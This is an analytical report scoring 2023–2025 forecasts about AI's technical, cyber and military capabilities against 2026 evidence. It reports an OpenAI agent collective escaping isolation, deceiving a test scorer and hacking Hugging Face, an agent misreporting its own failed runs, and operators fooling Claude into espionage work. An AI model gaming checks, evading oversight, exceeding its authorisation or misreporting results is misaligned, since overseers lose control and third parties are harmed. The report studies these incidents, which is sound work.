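Some people in national security were preparing for AI that would be very good at technical work. On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified before the Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, which Senator Rounds chaired. In his written statement, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if, "in the next few years," a leading lab announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers "at the touch of a button," each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

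The five problems in his title were a sudden "wonder weapon," a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself. He said the emergence of AGI was plausible and its pace uncertain. The million programmers were a planning scenario, so they can't be scored as a forecast. But planning for them makes sense only if AI might program for long stretches without mistakes piling up, and Kannegieter doubted it could.

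### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the best evidence on which expectation was closer. Its staff pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of tasks against the clock. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

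Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

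METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a long task. The debugging example is close to the situation that worried Kannegieter.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes that August. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

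The first and last figures alone imply slower growth. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours. The two rates are consistent, because a trend fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through the first and last of them, but 4.2 months is the safer description of the whole period.

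Even that comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks along the way. Its older set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. But when METR (2026) enlarged the set that January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

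Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distorts comparisons with older models more than it affects growth since March 2025, which started from a time horizon of one hour.

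The pace also surprised people who work on these measurements. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November are close to her original forecast, as far as results from different task sets can be compared.

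An agent's ability to finish a day's worth of connected work at all is what matters for the argument about compounding errors. If a 27-hour task took 1,000 steps, completing it half the time would require fewer than one uncorrected mistake per 1,400 steps. METR doesn't publish the real number of steps, so this is only an illustration, but it shows roughly how reliably agents must avoid or repair mistakes.

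Succeeding half the time is still a low standard, and Kannegieter's claim holds up better at a higher one. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability but only a little over one hour at 80 percent. If its error rate were constant, the 80 percent horizon would be nearly four hours. Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve, and part from agents sometimes failing tasks that should be very easy. A manager who wanted work to be right four times out of five could not safely assign tasks anywhere near 12 hours long.

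Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with full instructions and a definite measure of success, and agents do much worse when a person judges the whole result. The November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, one of those Webster had named as skeptics, said that this did not surprise him.

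### AI research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has published figures on research on AI, the work Kannegieter had in mind. The company took the measurements itself, and it benefits when customers and investors believe its models can replace expensive labor.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an increase from 13 to 35 percent.

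These figures allow a test of the compounding formula. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Squaring the 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks gives 21 percent for the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35 percent. For March, the formula gives about 5 percent, and they achieved 13 percent. Success fell with length, as Kannegieter would have expected, but much more slowly than compounding implies. The test is rough because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different kinds of work at different lengths.

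The averages combine very different success rates across tasks. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for faults, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is programming, so being able to test code doesn't by itself make all programming easy for an agent. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, even though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

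METR, an outside team, examined Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's errors cancel out its value. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it.

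A small experiment supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI, so it measures how much the newer model improved on the older one, not how much AI helps overall.

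### Epoch's test on its own work

The strongest evidence for Kannegieter's view comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Its staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project, running a pilot experiment and designing a chart, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the required points and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

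In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work.

An error from the previous round fits the argument in Kannegieter's article. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, while testing other models, allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The agent received no error message and presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who used its report without checking it.

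Epoch's standard is demanding, though. A score of 100 percent means a manager could hand over the task entirely, and many first drafts by competent people would fall short of that. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their own work. Removing tasks once a model can do them makes a score of zero more likely. Scores are also rising quickly. Fable 5.1 averaged 65 percent in October, and its successor scored 17 points higher three weeks later.

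Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google to see how long a task agents could finish 80 percent of the time. For the best model of September 2026, the chart-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes he drew from OpenAI's data.

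Part of this gap comes from Naam's method. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another index; METR didn't measure it. When he matched the estimate to the model OpenAI was using, the ratio fell to 33. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But OpenAI's figures support his general point without extrapolation. If its agents complete 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, their horizon at 50 percent reliability is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best result. Real research has vaguer goals and more hidden context than a test, and agents handle it less well.

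### Useless, or not yet a replacement

Kannegieter's claim that a research bot would be useless if it fabricated even occasionally is rated "failed." Agents do meet his condition, since they still make mistakes and sometimes build on them, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch. But OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive, and METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, thinks AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research. Even if OpenAI's own figures were double the true ones, its agents would not be useless.

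He wrongly assumed that a worker must be reliable before it can contribute. People make mistakes too, and laboratories deal with them through tests, reviews and repeated experiments. An agent that is right half the time can save a researcher hours if checking its work takes minutes, but it saves nothing if checking takes as long as doing the work. This may be why agents have changed programming faster than they have changed how researchers choose questions.

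Kannegieter also argued that important work would still need human oversight and that AI would not replace people until someone addressed these shortcomings. That has held through December 2026. Epoch's staff could not hand any of the tasks in their test over to AI, and OpenAI's agents still fail to finish more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. It is much less clear how long this will hold, because the agents' success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months.

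Mitre's scenario is closer than it was but has not happened. The best public models match or beat skilled professionals on many well-defined programming tasks, and a company can run as many copies as its computing power allows. They don't yet match top programmers across the whole job, as the 25 percent success rate on OpenAI's serving code shows, and the copies are expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and the same usage for a million people would cost $2.4 billion a day. Mitre had asked the Senate to plan for the possibility within "the next few years," and 20 months later that advice looks sensible.

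## Expectations that AI would change cyber operations only slowly

Few of the national security skeptics made testable forecasts about AI and hacking. They wrote mostly about AGI, reliability and battlefield decisions. The clearest cautious forecasts with dates come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that assesses threats to the country's computer systems. Its analysts took no side on AGI, so this report treats their forecasts as an official baseline, not as skeptics' claims.

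### What NCSC and Lindsay expected

On January 24, 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment of the next two years. It said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It thought more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and probably out of reach for groups without expertise, money and good training data. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, and "almost certain" to mean 95 percent or more.

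An intrusion usually has several stages. The attackers study a target and get in by tricking someone or using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. They then move from the first machine to more valuable ones and copy out data. The NCSC estimated how much AI would help at each stage. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift."

| Stage | What attackers do | Expected help for highly capable states | Expected help for less-skilled attackers |
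|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the target and look for ways in | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering | Trick people into giving up access | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools | Write malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Spread from one machine to others | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
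| Exfiltration | Copy out data | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts expected AI to help most with reading and writing, such as composing a convincing fake email or summarizing stolen files. They thought that finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network would depend on human experts for the time being. They did not separately estimate how much AI would help with deciding what to do next, the step that connects all the others. The omission is understandable because most people in early 2024 used language models to answer one question at a time, but agents later made a large difference to that step.

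The NCSC was more worried by May 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* noted that attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days. The agency expected AI-assisted discovery of flaws to become the most significant development. It still considered fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop," but it also warned that technical surprise was likely.

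Lindsay raised a different doubt in November 2025, writing that people with something to gain often exaggerate the danger of catastrophic cyber warfare, while espionage is more common and more mundane. He also quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which fictional defense officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless." He gave no date or measure for his claim about exaggeration, so it is too vague to score as a forecast, but it is a reason to check whether attackers have used AI to steal secrets or to disable countries.

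### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that went well beyond the NCSC's expectations for lateral movement. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

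The group's software divided each operation into small technical tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take.

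In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and analyzing a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. One person working this way could supervise many intrusions at once.

Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Kannegieter expected the same weakness to ruin long research projects, but it does less harm to spying. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, and a group that attacks 30 organizations can be satisfied with getting into four or five.

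Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude for cyber defense and can observe only what happens on its own service. But its account includes details that embarrass the company, such as how easily the operators deceived its model.

NCSC's 2024 assessment was partly right. Its judgment that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 is consistent with Anthropic's description of this campaign as the first documented case of its kind. But the forecast covered the two years to January 2026, and before then a state group had automated much of its lateral movement, a stage at which NCSC expected AI to give minimal help. The help was more than minimal even if the hackers were skilled enough to do the work by hand, because Claude did most of the labor and NCSC counted greater efficiency as help.

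The agency had also assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI," such as AGI. Reasoning models and agents fell short of that, so the assumption held and doesn't excuse the incorrect forecast. The agency's forecast that attacks would increase in volume and impact can't be scored, because it gave no figure and nobody can separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

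### What the British tests measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has the longest public series of measurements. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2025 could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but it uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success. In late 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since done much better than either trend predicted.

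The tests no longer had tasks long enough to measure the best models' horizons properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Six tasks are a small sample, however, and AISI had timed only a few people on them.

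AISI's two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, come closer to a real operation because the model has to plan a whole attack. A version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts and solved the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. If one mistake ruined an attack and mistakes were independent, six successes in ten would require getting each step right about 98.4 percent of the time. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access, so it didn't have to break in. AISI says the results don't show how well models would do against defended systems.

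Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics accused the company of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview was therefore not unique, but this doesn't mean its abilities were small, since both models were far ahead of the earlier trend in AISI's tests.

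### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a defended company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. No human attacker directed the agents, and OpenAI had not intended the attack.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents responded by finding a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software system, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

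Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how flags were obtained, so the calculated flags would have been enough.

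Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The company reported that the attackers got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal data. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether they had affected customers' data.

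METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could also redact their findings, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The main facts are still fairly secure because the victim's own account describes the same attack.

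The NCSC's prediction that skilled attackers would need to stay involved until 2027 was wrong. These agents chose a target, broke in and spread without a human operator. The agency also made a more careful claim, that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely." That wording allowed about a one-in-three chance of such attacks, so a single case is evidence against the claim but doesn't prove it wrong. Someone with a high standard for "advanced" might not count the case at all.

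The agents also had resources few attackers could match. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some running on an unreleased model. OpenAI has warned that hostile groups may adopt such collectives of agents.

### Spies, criminals and the Iran-linked account

Human attackers used AI more cautiously than the agents at OpenAI did, but the practice spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reported that state services, criminal groups and lone individuals had all adopted the Chinese group's way of working. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

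In one case, an actor whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took the complete development software for a military drone's vision system. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it passed. Attackers normally have to spend time and money on new tools each time defenders learn to recognize the old ones, and automation greatly reduces both.

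Criminals got similar help from AI. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In the same operation, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop described Anthropic's report as evidence that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. That is a strong conclusion to draw from cases Anthropic chose because they were notable. But the cases give some support to NCSC's 2024 view that there was a "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would matter less over time.

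The Iran-linked case was closer to war, since the United States was fighting Iran when Anthropic reported it in September 2026. The user had Claude collect public information about American naval forces and turn it into targeting recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Claude helped build software that tracked ships using open sources. The resulting "targeting handbooks" included the names of American personnel, taken from photo captions, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026).

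Most of this was intelligence work rather than hacking. Schuler (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that the user also researched possible flaws in shipboard systems, but the part of that research IANS describes was a catalog of flaws that were already public. Anthropic banned the account and passed what it knew to the authorities. It could not tell whether Iran had used any of the material in an operation, so the case shows an attempt to get military value from a language model, with an unknown result.

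None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards, at least for Mythos. The attacks in the report lagged behind the capabilities AISI had measured in tests.

### No disabling attack so far

None of these incidents disabled a country. The Chinese and Russian groups stole information, the criminals stole data to sell or use for extortion, and OpenAI's agents tried to find out how a test was scored. The nearest thing to physical disruption was a claim by the ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reported this only as their claim.

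This pattern fits, but doesn't prove, Lindsay's view that espionage deserves more attention than catastrophe. A state that could shut down an enemy's power grid would have good reason to hide that ability until a war. Companies such as Anthropic also see only the attackers who use their products, and a capable government could run its own models.

It is too early to judge the fear in *AI 2027*, because the scenario concerned AI much more capable than today's. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when AISI tested it, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.) People who rely on free models are therefore already about six months behind people who have the best ones, and nobody has become defenseless because of it. But the same gap might matter more between stronger systems.

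### What defenders gained, and Danzig's case for hurry

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in with the help of a language model, which sorted its security alerts and connected the signals that revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

The commercial models Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials there. Few victims have Hugging Face's experience with AI. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defense by 2027, and it predicted a divide between systems that kept up and a large number that didn't.

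Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In May 2026 AISI wrote that defenders had already reported significant advances in this work. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but a software company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, so it is not obvious which side gains more in the long run.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought governments shouldn't wait to find out how quickly AI would change cyber operations. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said he doubted the concept of AGI and expected AI to advance quickly in some areas, including cyber operations, and slowly in others. He thought the first side to gain the new cyber capabilities could repair its own systems, or plant exploits in an opponent's, before the other side caught up. He called this advantage significant but perishable.

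Danzig thought talk of AGI could become an excuse for delay. He compared it to a 1990s argument over vaccinating troops against anthrax, when some members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The biologist Joshua Lederberg told them no such vaccine was coming. Danzig said the Pentagon already knew that AI mattered, and "what they need to do is to get out of bed." He wanted more senior officials with real expertise and closer ties to AI companies. He also wanted more weight given to cyber operations, which tend to lose out in budgets because no separate service represents them.

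That is advice, but his claim that the change was already under way was supported within two months, when Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign. He doubted AGI but did not expect hacking to change slowly, unlike people who treated the two questions as one. He also did not expect AI to end the contest between attackers and defenders, and nothing since then suggests that it has.

Based on AISI's comparison of open and closed models, if defenders get a new model first, they have perhaps four to seven months before anyone can download a comparable one. The gap was six to ten months for earlier models. An organization that takes a year to install security fixes would benefit little from this head start.

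## The claim that language models had little military use

By 2025 spies and criminals were using language models to break into computer networks. In 2023 several senior Pentagon officials had doubted that the models were ready for a different job, helping armed forces plan and carry out strikes.

### What Pentagon officials said in 2023

In June 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said of ChatGPT and similar programs that he found "limited utility in that type of AI for the military, so far," but added that he and others were still looking. He said nobody could trust the documents these programs wrote, and mentioned a lawyer whose ChatGPT-written brief cited cases that didn't exist. According to DefenseScoop, he saw "a ways to go yet before we can rely on tools like that" for operation orders, in which commanders tell units what to do, when, and with what support.

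Kendall had already told his scientific advisory board to quickly study military uses of generative AI, and he said "there is potential there for assistance" with some tasks, Breaking Defense reported. He was more enthusiastic about other kinds of AI, which he expected to help with recognizing patterns, choosing targets and sorting intelligence. He said AI more broadly had "revolutionary potential."

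Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at DEF CON that August that people tend to mistake fluent language for rational thought, and that checking a model's answers by hand takes a lot of mental effort. He therefore opposed using the models without reliable automatic checks on their output, and he wanted developers to agree on conditions a model must meet before use, like those for self-driving cars. According to The Decoder, he also named coding as one of many useful applications.

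Maynard Holliday, a deputy chief technology officer at the Pentagon, ruled out ChatGPT only "in its present instantiation" and expected the Pentagon to use models trained on its own data. He told DefenseScoop that language, images and electronic signals would have to be "melded" before the military could use such models.

Other officials were more hopeful. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in May 2023 that generative AI "definitely can make us better, faster, stronger," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Explores Generative AI Utility in Combat*.

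### Not ready in 2023

Kendall's main remark, which described the software of mid-2023, is rated "held." ChatGPT made things up, and officers had no frontier model on the classified networks where they plan operations. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Anthropic was the first company to put one there, through a partnership with the software company Palantir announced in November 2024.

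Kendall's own department was also cautious. In September 2023 the Space Force temporarily banned its members from using generative AI for official work (Harpley, *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, 2023). In June 2024, members of the Air Force and Space Force got their own chatbot on a secure system (Harpley, *Air Force Launches Its Own Generative AI Chatbot*, 2024). As Martell said, programmers could already get some use out of language models in 2023, which is consistent with Kendall's view that their utility was limited rather than nonexistent.

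His comment about operation orders came closer to a forecast, but without a date it is too vague to score.

Most of what Martell said was advice. His judgment about coding has held up well. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that Claude "has a good use case on coding." But CSIS notes that neither the government nor its contractors have said publicly whether AI writes the code for the military's main targeting software.

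Holliday's forecast about what the Pentagon would use was partly right. The Pentagon runs language models on its classified networks, as he expected, but it has mostly taken commercial models, or derivatives of them, and connected them to its data through other software. Training on classified data is harder. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that the department couldn't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data and was asking Congress to pay for secure ones (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The military did combine language, images and signals, but by linking separate programs in one system.

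### How a language model fits into Maven

That system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have computers scan the drone video that analysts had no time to watch.

Drones, satellites, radars and other sensors send data to Maven. CSIS reports that the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision models, rather than language models, do the first search of the images. They are trained to recognize particular objects, and they put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check these labels.

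A language model can then work with records of what the vision models found and with written material such as intelligence reports. For example, it might connect trucks that appeared near a warehouse on several nights with a report that mentions the warehouse by another name. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts work out what an enemy intends and propose courses of action.

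Palantir's software passes data and requests to the language model and returns the model's answers. One tool lets users ask about documents they upload, and another lets them set up assistants for particular jobs. Palantir says it can replace one company's model with another's because users reach the model through this software.

Once someone has selected a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. According to a Guardian report summarized in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, it also recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. It isn't clear which of these functions use a language model. A person can then order the strike in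 the same program and watch the result.

This arrangement answers part of Kendall's objection. A model that looks up a coordinate in a database is less likely to invent one than a chatbot answering from memory, and an analyst can compare the location with an image. It is harder for the analyst to notice that a summary has left out a crucial report. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defense institute, describes the degree of human oversight during the Iran campaign as unclear.

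### The numbers from Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026, two years and eight months after Kendall's remark. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to an April 8 White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, who now holds Martell's old job, credited Maven with helping make this possible and spoke of the troops' "insatiable appetite" for AI.

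The Washington Post reported on March 4 that the military had used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted part of the article. In another part, which Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, the Post cited unnamed people who said that during planning for a possible strike, Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets," gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

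Some later accounts merge these two facts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude in Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. The quoted Post passages report only that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets during the planning and that American forces struck about 1,000 on the first day. They don't give the number of suggested targets that were struck. Planners could have chosen many of the thousand by other means, including years of ordinary intelligence work.

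Analysts also disagree about how unusual the first day was. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, the CSIS figure seems too high, unless it refers to a much smaller staff than the one that worked on Iraq.

Usage figures are better evidence that the military made heavy use of language models in particular. Companies measure this use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven's peak daily usage rose 4,425 percent during the campaign, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. That implies an earlier peak of perhaps 440 million tokens a day.

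Maven had between 50,000 and 100,000 users at the time, so the peak works out to 200,000 to 400,000 tokens per user. Breaking Defense puts the upper end for a heavy civilian user, such as someone writing code with AI, at 250,000 a day. Most Maven users probably weren't typing that much, so much of the total likely came from software that fed documents and data to the models automatically. But token counts only measure how much text the models processed, and much of their output could have been useless.

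The number of users has also grown quickly. More than 20,000 military personnel used Maven in May 2025, according to Post text quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. Harper reports that Mazol said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A fivefold increase in 16 months means doubling about every seven months, close to Palantir's claim of every six. These counts include people who only look at Maven's map, so they don't measure how many use a language model.

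### Claude, Grok and a lawsuit about gas turbines

The most specific claim about a language model in the campaign comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without permits that the NAACP believes the law requires. The turbines power data centers that run Grok, xAI's language model. On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit, and attached a sworn declaration from Stanley.

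The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) says that Grok, working through Maven, enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Stanley's wording, as quoted in The Debrief (2026), is slightly different: "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" (MSS is Maven). He offered this as evidence of the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that he credited to the "Grok Gov Model," the government version of Grok.

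Stanley credited Maven's workflows with the strikes and then praised Grok for the efficiency, so his statement could be accurate even if Grok was one of several models in Maven and did a small part of the work. Some press accounts went much further. The Debrief wrote that Grok had fired thousands of missiles, which nothing in his declaration supports. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that Stanley didn't explain how military operators had used Grok.

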